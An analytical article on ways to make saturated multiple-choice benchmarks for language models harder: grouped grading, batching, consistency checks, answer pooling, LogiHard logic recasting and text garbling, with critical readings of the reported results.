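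Eltahir and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with answer pooling, which groups questions and merges their options into one list. When they increased the groups from three questions to six, the all-correct rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%. Larger groups left more room for scores to rise, but the five models in the comparison kept the same order at every group size.

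### Several problems in one prompt

Evaluators can also put several questions in one prompt but grade each separately. This removes the p^N effect, so any fall in the average score must come from how the model handles the longer task or from noise.

Older models handled simple batches well. In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) gave seven models batches of up to 100 short texts to classify, for example by sentiment or topic. Accuracy per text was 75.5% when the models classified texts one at a time and 72.3% in batches. The wording of the task made a much bigger difference. The researchers requested the same information about the same texts in two ways. Accuracy was 32 points lower when they asked the models to list, by number, the texts in each class, one class at a time, than when they asked for the class of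 each text in turn.

They also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on batches of reasoning problems. The models had little trouble with batches from one benchmark but struggled more when a batch mixed problems from different benchmarks. In 82% of comparisons, accuracy on the mixed batches was lower than the models' scores on single problems would predict, by an average of 13.5% in those cases. A format that pairs a law question with a chemistry question may therefore be harder than one that pairs two law questions.

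Two 2025 studies of reasoning models seem to disagree. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 batches of 5, 10 or 15 questions from the same dataset. Accuracy per question, averaged over both models, rose from 75.0% when questions were given singly to 78.2% in batches of 15, while the models wrote 76% less reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overthinking, since a model that works on one question at length may abandon a correct answer or run out of space before giving one.

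Batching consistently reduces reasoning by a large amount, but the rise in accuracy is less certain. Each dataset contributed only 100 questions. On GPQA, o1 went from 79% to 83% with batches of five, but the standard error of that change is more than five points if the two runs are treated as independent. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's average gain comes from one dataset, where its score rose from 71% to 97% while o1's rose by one point.

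Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, found losses instead. They tested 34 models on seven benchmarks with up to 12 questions per prompt, and rotated the questions so that each appeared once in every position. These are some of their results, with the scores for several questions averaged over four batch sizes:

| Benchmark | Model | One question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
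| MATH500 (competition maths) | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| MATH500 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 69.9% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | o3-mini | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | o4-mini | 76.3% | 73.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.8% | 68.0% |

Problem difficulty explains some of the disagreement. In both studies, the strongest models lost at most about two points on batches of easy arithmetic, and Pan and colleagues found the largest losses on competition problems. But several weaker models lost more than 20 points even on easy arithmetic.

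The two studies had opposite results on GPQA. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% in Srivastava and colleagues' batches of 15, but it was only 81% in batches of ten, so much of that gain may be noise. Nearly all the models that Pan and colleagues tested on GPQA Diamond lost accuracy, some by more than ten points, so the losses are better supported than the gain.

Pan and colleagues say that putting several questions in one prompt makes old benchmarks better at telling models apart, and on MATH500 it does. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, scored 93.0% and 94.6% on single questions, a gap of about one standard error. With several questions per prompt, they scored 66.8% and 89.0%, a gap of more than eight standard errors even if each of the 500 questions is counted only once. Each question is still graded separately, so the wider gap can't come from combining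 several questions into one grade.

Performance on grouped questions depends partly on skills that have little to do with mathematics. The strongest models often skipped questions after the first. Some small models repeated themselves endlessly or ran out of space. Models did better when the easy questions came first, and those that used up most of their reasoning on the first question did worst overall. A laboratory may well want to measure how a model divides its effort, but the result should not count as a new measurement of mathematical ability.

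On GPQA Diamond, the only multiple-choice test in the set, putting several questions in one prompt barely changed the spread among the strong models. The scores of the four in the table spanned 8.6 points on single questions and 8.5 points with several. MMLU's questions are mostly easier than GPQA's, so putting a few of them in one prompt would probably lower most strong reasoning models' scores only slightly.

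Chaining problems together can lower a model's score much more than p^N predicts. In *R-Horizon* (2025), each maths problem after the first contains a number that the model has to calculate from its previous answer, and a chain counts only if every answer is right. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 93.7% on single problems from the 2024 AIME and 69.2% on chains of five, close to the predicted 72%. On the 2025 problems, its score fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, far below the predicted 67%.

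One explanation for the added errors in chained questions is that a model must also keep track of earlier results, which *h1* (2025) treats as a separate ability from solving each step. In *R-Horizon*, though, most of the added errors were ordinary reasoning mistakes within a single problem, and models often stopped before the end of the chain. Chaining also requires new text to link the questions, and few factual multiple-choice questions contain a number that could serve as the link.

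### Asking the same question again

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one question, but their errors are much less likely to be independent. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychology. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of the prompt that differ only in details that should not matter.

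CircularEval, which *MMBench* (2023) introduced for models that answer questions about images, grades repeated attempts at the same question together. It rotates the options so that a four-option question appears four times, with the correct answer in each position once. A model gets credit only if it is right every time. Testing can stop at the first failure, so it usually takes fewer than four times as many queries as the normal test.

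CircularEval was meant to reduce credit for guessing and for favouring a position. A model that always answers A scores 25% on a normal four-option test with evenly distributed answers, but 0% under CircularEval. A model that guesses at random each time has a 1/256 chance of getting all four rotations of a question right. But a model can still get credit for guessing if it guesses consistently. For example, a model that always picks the longest option will pick the same one in every rotation, so it still scores 25% if the longest option is right a quarter of the time.

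*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) shows how much the rule can change scores. On SITE, a test of spatial reasoning, three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family got these results:

| Model | Original order | Average over rotations | Right in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0% | 61.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9% | 69.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 80.1% | 78.3% | 72.4% |

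If nano's errors were independent across four rotations, its average accuracy of 61.5% would lead it to answer 14% of questions correctly in all four. It did so for 48%, so its errors are strongly correlated. It nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong.

The gap between nano and GPT-5 grew from 9.1 to 24.5 points. The wider gap is a real gain here because each question still counts once, so the number of results stays the same and the standard error grows by only about 11%. About half of the extra gap also appears in the plain average over rotations, so a laboratory could get much of the benefit without all-or-nothing scoring. That average is slightly distorted because questions with more options have more rotations and so count more.

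This method may reveal fewer inconsistent answers in newer models. In *SO-Arena* (2026), 14 of 18 models scored above 0.8 on a measure of whether they keep the same answer when only the order of the options changes.

### When consistency adds information

How much a consistency score adds to ordinary accuracy depends on how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose two models have 90% accuracy, but the first has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, while the second always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always fails the rest. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first scores 66% and the second 90%. Someone who needs the same answer every day would much prefer the second, but ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish them.

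If p_i is a model's chance of answering question i correctly, its accuracy is the average of p_i and its score for N repeated attempts is the average of p_i^N. If each model's errors are independent and equally likely on every question, the second number is the first raised to the power N, so it adds no information. It also adds none if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, because the two numbers are then equal. Consistency grading is informative between these extremes, especially when models with similar accuracy differ in how their errors cluster.

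The same reasoning applies to groups of different questions. If a model tends to understand a passage completely or not at all, its errors cluster by passage and its all-correct rate is higher than p^N. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed almost no such clustering on QuALITY, so its all-correct rate there provides very little information beyond its accuracy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google released in November 2026, combines repeated attempts with variants of each question. It contains 544 short text and image prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of prompts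 correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Their scores on this stricter measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest.

A fall from about 97% to 86% does not necessarily indicate a hidden weakness, because four independent answers at 96–98% accuracy would all be right 85–92% of the time. But the criterion must be stricter than four correct answers per family. Under that rule, a model at 96% could fail at most 16% of the families, even if no two of its errors fell in the same one, and the least consistent of the five models failed 19.5%. If a family requires four correct attempts at each of its four prompts, or 16 correct answers, independent errors would give a pass rate of only 52–72%. On that reading, the models did much better than independence predicts, and a few troublesome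 prompts account for most of their failures.

The consistency scores seem to separate these models. The best and worst of the five are 11.9 points apart, nearly three standard errors with 136 families, while their single-try scores differ by at most about two points. This is decent evidence that the models really differ in reliability, although it compares the two extremes, which were chosen after the scores were known.

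The scores are weaker evidence of how reliable models are on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture may be perfectly consistent on MMLU, and a laboratory would have to repeat MMLU's own questions to find out.

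## Pooling the options of related questions

Answer pooling, which Eltahir and colleagues proposed in September 2026, merges the option lists of related questions. A model gets several questions about one passage or topic, followed by a single list of all their options, and has to assign each question its answer, using each option at most once. Grading questions in groups, by contrast, changes how many right answers a model needs for credit but leaves each question with its own short list of options.

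Suppose a passage describes how fog delayed a ferry, so that a traveller called Ines missed her train and spent the night with her aunt. An ordinary test might ask:

| Question | Correct answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the ferry late? | Fog | Engine trouble; a strike |
| Why did Ines miss her train? | Her ferry was late | She lost her ticket; she misread the timetable |
| Where did she spend the night? | At her aunt's house | In a hotel; at the station |

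The pooled version gives the model the three questions, followed by all nine options in random order. In the ordinary test, a model can answer the second question by elimination, using only the facts that Ines had her ticket and read the timetable correctly. In the pooled version it also has to reject fog, engine trouble and a strike, any of which could make someone miss a train.

Medical schools use a similar format called extended matching, in which several questions share a long list of options and students may reuse an option. *Multiple choice questions are superior to extended matching questions* (Eijsvogels, van den Brand and Hopman, 2013) found that, among first-year students in the Netherlands, extended matching was better at identifying excellent students and worse at identifying poor ones. But only the multiple-choice exam had a correction for guessing, and 21% of students failed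 it, compared with 8% for extended matching, so the result may reflect the marking more than the format. *Item format statistics and readability of extended matching questions* reports that extended matching questions were only slightly harder than other formats but separated strong students from weak ones better.

### The guessing floor

A model that assigns options at random has M choices for the first question, M − 1 for the second, and so on. For N questions there are M!/(M − N)! possible assignments, and only one is correct, so the chance of guessing a whole group right is

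(M − N)! / M!

Five questions with four options each make a pool of 20. If each option can be used only once, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 ways to assign answers, so the chance of guessing all five correctly is about 1 in 1.86 million. With separate lists, it is 1 in 1,024. The chance of guessing a single question correctly falls from 25% to 5%.

The formula assumes that a guesser can't tell which options belong to which question, but this is often obvious. For example, "engine trouble" doesn't answer "where did she spend the night?" On QuALITY, 82–97% of a model's choices came from the question's own four options, compared with 20% for random choice. A model that can sort the options but knows nothing else has about a 1 in 4 chance on each question, so its chance of guessing every answer correctly is much closer to 1 in 1,024 than to 1 in 1.9 million.

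Models can also do well on a pool without reading the passage. On RACE, models lost 43% of their accuracy on ordinary questions when the passages were removed, but only 37% on pooled ones. That leaves an average pooled score of roughly 48%, compared with the formula's floor of about 6% for one question. Some of this accuracy must come from general knowledge, and the other questions and options in a pool may also reveal part of what the passage says.

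### Elimination credit and the assumption behind it

Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between a model's ordinary and pooled accuracy its elimination credit. They reason that pooling adds options without removing any, so a model that recognises the right answer should still find it. A model that chose the answer only because the other three looked worse may now prefer an option from another question. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* had already suggested that models often choose this way.

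This reasoning holds only if no other option in the pool also answers the question. In the ferry example, "fog" is also a defensible answer to why Ines missed her train. To look for such cases, Eltahir and colleagues gave three models the passage, a question, the pool and the correct answer, and asked whether any other option was also fully correct. They flagged a question if at least two of the models named another correct option.

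On QuALITY, the check flagged 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%). The models named another question's correct answer in 36 cases and a distractor in 77. The main results still include these questions. When Eltahir and colleagues left out every group with a flagged question, the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly rose from 52.0% to 56.2%.

Ambiguity matters most for the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, because its score on QuALITY fell by only 3.2 points. That drop amounts to 48 questions, fewer than half of the 113 flagged, so ambiguous options could in principle account for all of it. They can't explain the losses of 20 points or more among weaker models. The check is uncertain, because the three screening models were also among those tested and can misjudge a passage. A human review of the flagged questions would resolve much of the uncertainty with little work.

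### Large losses for most models and small ones for the best

Eltahir and colleagues pooled eight benchmarks and tested eighteen models, with reasoning switched off or, where that was impossible, at its lowest setting. For QuALITY they first removed every question that at least two of three models could answer without the passage, which was half of them. The table shows accuracy per question for six of the eleven text models, before and after pooling:

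| Model | QuALITY | RACE | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% → 92.3% | 96.3% → 92.9% | 89.8% → 88.6% | 88.7% → 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% → 87.3% | 95.8% → 86.3% | 77.6% → 72.2% | 64.8% → 56.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% → 74.6% | 91.8% → 76.8% | 72.5% → 51.8% | 51.1% → 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% → 56.2% | 88.2% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 68.7% | 65.5% → 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% → 58.3% | 88.2% → 71.6% | 42.4% → 31.2% | 31.1% → 29.9% |
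| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% → 46.7% | 89.5% → 63.7% | 42.6% → 25.0% | 31.6% → 23.4% |

Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark, including those with images and video. On QuALITY, the gap between the best and worst text models grew from 25 points to 46. This wider gap makes the test better at distinguishing between models, unlike the wider gaps that come from grading several questions together. Each question is still scored separately, so the noise in the gap grew by only about an eighth.

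Eltahir and colleagues' claim that elimination credit is largest for the weakest models broadly holds on QuALITY but not on GPQA, where Gemma 3 12B had the lowest ordinary score and lost only 1.2 points, while gpt-oss-120b lost 14.7. A model that is already guessing among a question's own four options can lose few points, and Gemma's pooled score of 29.9% is close to the 25% that such guessing would give.

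Part of the drop in scores under pooling comes from fewer lucky guesses. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) corrects for luck with the same calculation that turns GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU into about 25% answered without guessing. The correction reduces Qwen2.5-7B's drop on QuALITY from 23.7 points to 16.6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's drop on MMLU-Pro from 1.2 points to about half a point. It probably overstates the effect of luck, because it assumes that a model guessing in the pool chooses among all the options, when models mostly guess among a few.

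The drop looks much larger when measured by the share of pooled groups that a model gets entirely right. Gemini 3.8 Flash got every question right in 68.3% of the groups on QuALITY, compared with 78.7% when it answered the same questions separately. But a model with 92.3% accuracy and independent errors would get 67.0% of groups of five entirely right, since 0.923⁵ = 0.670. Most of the gap between 95.5% and 68.3% comes from requiring five correct answers at once.

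### Two controls that point in different directions

A pooled prompt is longer than an ordinary one and asks for several answers, which could lower scores even if the options did no harm. Eltahir and colleagues tested this by replacing every distractor in the pool with a correct answer from an unrelated group. The number of questions and options stayed the same. They also built pools from questions about different passages or fields, in which each question kept its own distractors. These are the average scores of five open models:

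| Format | QuALITY | RACE | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 75.8% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Pool from one passage or field | 59.6% | 71.6% | 29.3% |
| Pool from different passages or fields | 38.7% | 77.5% | 31.7% |
| Pool with unrelated distractors | 84.2% | not tested | not tested |

With unrelated distractors, all eleven text models did at least as well on QuALITY as on the ordinary test. That rules out prompt length as the main cause of the losses, since a model that couldn't handle twenty options would have done worse. Lee and Son found something similar using lists of up to 100 Korean sentences, one of which had a spelling or spacing error. For most models, padding the prompt with irrelevant text had much less effect than adding similar sentences to choose from.

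Eltahir and colleagues go further and conclude that the pooled format doesn't lower accuracy at all. The control can't show that, because the easier distractors could hide a drop of several points. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with pictures, the scores of seven image models rose from 39.5% to 79.8% when the distractors were unrelated.

Results from the mixed pools suggest that some such effect exists. If models lost accuracy mainly because neighbouring questions supplied plausible wrong answers, taking those questions from other passages should have restored most of the lost accuracy. On RACE, it restored only a third. Having four passages in the prompt instead of one may have lowered scores, but GPQA has no passages, and models also recovered only about a third there. The GPQA result is less certain because it covers just 335 questions. The mixed pools on QuALITY are little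 help here, because putting five long articles in one prompt lowered scores a great deal.

The models' choices also don't fit the explanation that scores fell only because models could no longer eliminate options. On QuALITY, no model chose an option from another question more than 18% of the time, yet Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b each lost almost 24 points. So at least six points of each loss came from questions where the model chose one of the original distractors, which it had been able to reject before. Allowing models to reuse options changed their scores by less than three points, so the one-use rule explains at most part of these errors.

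Position bias is one possible explanation for the accuracy lost when options are pooled. On Lee and Son's hardest lists of 100 options, the Korean model EXAONE 4.0 chose one of the first ten 31 percentage points more often than the correct answer appeared there. A better control for pooling would put the five questions in one prompt but keep each question's options directly below it. Any loss in that control would come from handling several questions at once, and any further loss with pooled options would come from merging the lists.

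### Larger groups

Adding questions can make a pool harder. Eltahir and colleagues tried groups of three to six questions on QuALITY, which increased the pool from 12 options to 24. The five open models' per-question accuracy fell by between 4 and 7 points. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 45.8% to 41.5%.

Most of the drop in score seems to come from the first few added questions. Qwen3-32B scored about 13 points lower on pools of three questions than on ordinary questions in the main experiment, and only another 6 points lower on pools of six. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different selections of questions.

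Eltahir and colleagues suggest that developers could release the same questions at increasing difficulty as models improve. But most of the added difficulty comes from requiring more correct answers per group. With six questions per group, Qwen2.5-7B got 0% of groups fully correct, so the measure can't distinguish it from weaker models. The experiment didn't include Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it doesn't show whether larger groups would make the questions much harder for a strong model.

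### Deleting the correct answers

A pool can also test whether a model notices that an answer is missing. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five correct answers from each QuALITY pool and told the models to write "none" for any question without an answer. They compared this with separate questions that had "none of these" printed among the options. The table shows how often models answered "none":

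| Model | Pool, answer deleted | Pool, answer present | Printed "none", answer deleted | Printed "none", answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.3% | 20.3% | 89.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.2% | 14.4% | 88.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.2% | 4.6% | 75.8% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.3% | 2.6% | 56.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 3.2% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

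In the pool, seven of the eight open models answered 87–100% of the questions that no longer had a correct option. The test also distinguished between models with similar accuracy. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of the answerable questions right, but one detected missing answers more than twice as often as the other.

When "none" was printed as an option, every model chose it more often if the correct answer was missing. Nearly every model also chose it more often if the correct answer was present, but that increase was smaller. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two rates was practically zero in the pooled test and 35 points with the printed option, so the model had some ability to recognise a missing answer that the pooled test did not detect.

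The version that printed "none" as an option also presented the questions one at a time. In a third version, the questions were separate and the instruction allowed "none", but the option was not printed. Separating the questions produced most of the improvement for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered 70% of the unanswerable questions in the pool, 30% in the third version, and 24% when "none" was printed. For Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement came from printing "none". Its rate fell from 99.8% in the pool to 97.5% in the third version, and then to 45.7% with the printed option.

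Reasoning may matter even more. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct answers from MMLU-Pro's maths questions, let models reason, and told them to abstain if no option was valid. Qwen3-8B abstained on 89% of these questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 84%. Without reasoning, the same models detected only 1% and 16% of the missing answers in pools of MMLU-Pro questions from all subjects. The gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because Kim and Jung also presented questions one at a time with a penalty for wrong choices, and about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's responses were unusable. On a mixture of MMLU subjects, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 60%.

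Reasoning also doesn't solve the problem when a question depends on obscure facts. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models 194 questions from Arctic research, with high reasoning effort and a printed option to abstain. Replacing the correct answer with a distractor raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. One model abstained on 63% of the questions even when the correct answer was available.

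### Was the benchmark really not saturated?

Most of the benchmarks that Eltahir and colleagues used in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* were not saturated to begin with for the models they tested. On ordinary MMLU-Pro questions, the best model scored 89.8% and the second-best 77.6%. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, computed with its default setting from the eleven text models, is practically 0 for MMLU-Pro and 0.03 for QuALITY.

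The RACE results best support the title. The top five models were within 4.7 points of each other on ordinary questions and spread over 16.1 points after pooling, which lowered the index from 0.68 to 0.13. The gap between the two best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, grew from half a point to 6.6 points. With 380 questions, a 6.6-point gap is about three standard errors, so pooling separated two models that the original test could not.

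Pooling barely helps to separate the same two models on QuALITY. Their gap widened from 3.9 to 5.0 points, but the noise grew by nearly the same proportion, from 0.9 to 1.1 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's headroom below 100% rose from 4.5 to 7.7 points on QuALITY and from 10.2 to 11.4 on MMLU-Pro. Rebuilding the QuALITY pools with a different random selection moved some scores by almost 3 points, and Eltahir and colleagues say they don't interpret smaller differences. GPQA is the exception, with 7.5 points of new headroom, though they report no ambiguity check for it.

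The study also leaves out the models for which saturation is a problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's smallest and fastest line and ranked tenth on a widely used index of model ability in September 2026 (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). It scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro without reasoning, about the same as the 89% that an earlier Flash model scored with reasoning when it ranked third on that test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Stronger models that can check each option before answering may well lose less than the 1.2 points that Gemini 3.8 Flash lost when the options were pooled, so pooled MMLU-Pro could be nearly as saturated for them as the original.

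## Recasting questions as logic problems or damaged text

If the strongest models still score near the maximum after pooling, an evaluator can change the task more drastically. LogiHard turns the answer options into statements that the model must combine using rules of logic, and the garbling trick replaces characters in the text at random. Both methods have a setting that makes the same questions harder, so one old test could in principle supply a series of increasingly hard tests.

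### Turning options into statements

Liu and colleagues designed LogiHard for questions with exactly four options and one correct answer. A program turns the options into statements I to IV and writes new options that combine them. The model has to select every new option that is true, without being told how many there are. Liu and colleagues used "none of the above" only as a baseline.

MMLU's question about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 is easy to convert. The four statements are that the list contains (I) 75, (II) 76, (III) 22 and (IV) 23 numbers. The program might then offer these options:

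| New option | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Only I | False | I is false |
| B. I or II | True | II is true |
| C. III or IV | False | Both are false |
| D. Not II | False | II is true |
| E. Neither I nor IV | True | Both are false |
| F. None of the four | False | II is true |

The correct response is B and E. The program can work this out without any arithmetic, because the old key marks II as true and the others as false. An "or" option is true if it includes II, and a "not" or "neither" option is true if it leaves II out.

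The logical words in an item set its difficulty. Easy items use "only", medium items add "or", hard items must include a "not", and expert items add "neither ... nor". With six options there are 63 possible selections, so a random selection is right 1.6% of the time, compared with 25% on the original item.

Liu and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised the old answer can only guess at the new one. This is true if the model remembers only the letter B, but a model that remembers "76" can find statement II in the prompt and work out the new answer from there.

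### Wrong options that are not false

The new key is reliable only if the old key is right and every wrong option is false. In many questions, the wrong options are just worse than the right one. One converted exam question asks which statement most effectively challenges a scholar's claim that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan. The old key is II, that the groups who abstain also have a very poor diet. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted II but also classified III, that smoking and drinking are major causes of two deadly cancers, as a challenge. It therefore rejected "neither III nor IV", which is true under the new key.

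Claude's selection followed correctly from its judgements, and its view of III is easy to defend, although Liu and colleagues present this as a typical failure to combine judgements. WiCkeD's classifier labelled about a fifth of MMLU as best-answer questions like this one, so anyone converting MMLU should remove them first.

Questions about what follows from a set of premises have a similar problem. A conclusion that doesn't follow may still be true, but LogiHard treats it as false and counts "not IV" as correct. A careful reader could object that the premises establish neither IV nor its opposite. LogiHard uses automated theorem proving to verify the converted items, but this can't resolve the objection because it can only confirm that the new answer key agrees with the old one.

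### Results for twelve models and thirty people

The researchers started with 6,235 exam questions and ranked them by how difficult they seemed to be for Kimi-k2.5, a reasoning model. The ranking used nine features of the model's written reasoning, such as how often it changed its mind. Of the 2,000 hardest questions, they converted 539 and left 1,461 unchanged. Twelve models then took an adaptive test on each set, in which a program chooses every question to suit the model's estimated ability. These are the results for seven of them:

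| Model | Full original set | Hard questions, unchanged | Hard questions, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 82.0% | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 57.4% | 31.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 74.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1% | 56.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 59.5% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 72.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 78.5% | 51.7% | 5.0% |

Across all twelve, the average fell from 62.5% on the unchanged hard questions to 25.2% on the converted ones, with individual falls of 26 to 56 points. The size of each fall is approximate because the two sets contain different questions and the adaptive test gives different models different questions. Still, differences between the sets are unlikely to explain an average fall of 37 points.

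People had much less trouble. Thirty graduate-level volunteers answered 30 hard questions in both formats without a time limit, and scored 84.0% on the originals and 79.5% on the converted versions. This shows that educated people can understand the format. The comparison with the models is weaker, because the volunteers saw every question twice and took a fixed test instead of an adaptive one. Giving the models the same 30 questions would have been fairer.

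The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues say the adaptive test needs only 12 to 22 questions per set, but scores such as 38.33% and 31.67% correspond to 23/60 and 19/60, so those models seem to have answered the maximum of 60 questions. The standard error of a score on 60 questions is about six points, so noise could easily explain the gap between GLM-5 and GPT-5.4.

The researchers also tried the method on 128 MMLU questions about formal logic, philosophy, mathematics, computer science, law and medical ethics. Accuracy fell from 89.84% to 42.86%, which they take as confirmation that the method works in any domain. The first score is 115 out of 128, but no whole number of correct answers out of 128 gives 42.86%, so that score must come from a different number of questions or from an average over several models. A fall of 47 points is too large to be noise, but the sample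 is less than 1% of MMLU and is far too small and selective to predict scores on a fully converted version.

### Knowing the answer and failing the item

Liu and colleagues examined 408 failures on converted questions. In 367 of them (90%), the model made a mistake when turning its judgements of the four statements into a complete set of options. It misjudged the statements themselves in only 86 (21%), and some failures involved both mistakes. In 58% of all responses to converted questions, the model stopped after one or two correct options even though it had recognised others as valid in its reasoning. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a puzzle about which weekday each of five cars must stay off the road and noted that "only I", "not III" and "not IV" were all true, but selected just "only I".

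This is a serious drawback for a laboratory that uses MMLU to measure knowledge. If a model usually knows which original option is right and still fails the item, its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of law or medical ethics. The smoking question suggests that the split between the two kinds of error is imprecise, but the split would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion.

Models also struggle to select several answers when no logic is involved. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions with more than one correct option. The best model, o3, found the exact set of correct options for only 41.8% of them, and nearly all models selected too few. Telling three of the models how many answers were correct raised their average from 33% to 54%. The count contained no subject knowledge, so much of the difficulty was deciding how many options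 to select.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation for LogiHard, though. When a converted question had two or more true options, the models got 12.4% right. When it had just one, they still got only 31.2% right, half their average on the unchanged questions. Stopping early can't cause errors on these single-answer questions, because there are no further true options to miss. A model that got one wrong must have chosen a false option, either instead of the true one or alongside it, so judging the compounds or resisting extra choices is hard too.

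Selecting several answers may also be much easier with tools. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of difficult Chinese logic questions, seven models worked as agents that could run code. Questions with uncertain or multiple answers were among the easier kinds. Accuracy on them was 55.6%, or 58.7% when the agents also had a library for modelling logic problems. The questions differ from LogiHard's, but the result makes it less likely that models are generally unable to handle several answers.

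An evaluator could separate a model's knowledge from its ability to combine facts by asking whether each of statements I to IV is true, as well as for the final selection. The true-or-false answers would measure roughly what the old test measured, and the final selection would show how much accuracy the model loses when it combines them.

### Difficulty by formula

LogiHard also estimates each model's ability with item response theory. By this measure, the models lost 1.9 units on average, compared with 0.28 for the volunteers. These estimates depend on each item's difficulty and discrimination, which researchers normally fit to the answers of many test-takers. Liu and colleagues instead calculated difficulty from Kimi-k2.5's reasoning and assigned discrimination by level, from about 0.8 for easy items to 2.0 for expert ones.

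In the difficulty formula, going from the lowest to the highest combined score on the nine features changes an item's difficulty by only about 0.4 units, while a tenfold increase in the length of Kimi-k2.5's reasoning changes it by 1. An item therefore counts as hard largely because one model wrote a lot about it. Items are also scored before they are converted, so any difficulty the conversion adds probably shows up as lower ability in the models.

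The assigned discrimination is a bigger problem for anyone trying to renew a saturated test. It is based on the assumption that expert items separate models more sharply than easy ones, which is what the evaluator needs to find out. There is some evidence that the levels differ in difficulty. Within the expert items, accuracy fell from 52.1% for "only" to 48.3% for "or", 41.7% for "not" and 33.4% for "neither ... nor". But it's unclear what these percentages measure, since most are higher than any model's overall score on the converted questions.

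### The garbling trick

An older method makes the text harder to read but leaves the question and options intact. Bradley (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, used questions about a passage. A program replaces each character in the passage, with probability p, with a random one of 256 possible bytes. Repeating the test at several values of p gives a curve of accuracy against p.

About 33% of five-letter words stay intact at p = 0.2, 17% at p = 0.3 and 8% at p = 0.4. The model has to reconstruct what it can and then choose an answer from incomplete information.

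To make a test corpus, Bradley took 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose answers are phrases from the passage, and had GPT-4o write two wrong options for each. In early trials, the best model still scored about 65% with a completely garbled passage, nearly twice the score expected from guessing, because it could answer from general knowledge or rule out odd options. Bradley therefore asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro every question without its passage and kept only the 1,027 that both got wrong. Asking models whether they had enough information to answer didn't work as a filter, because they scored better than chance even on questions where they answered no.

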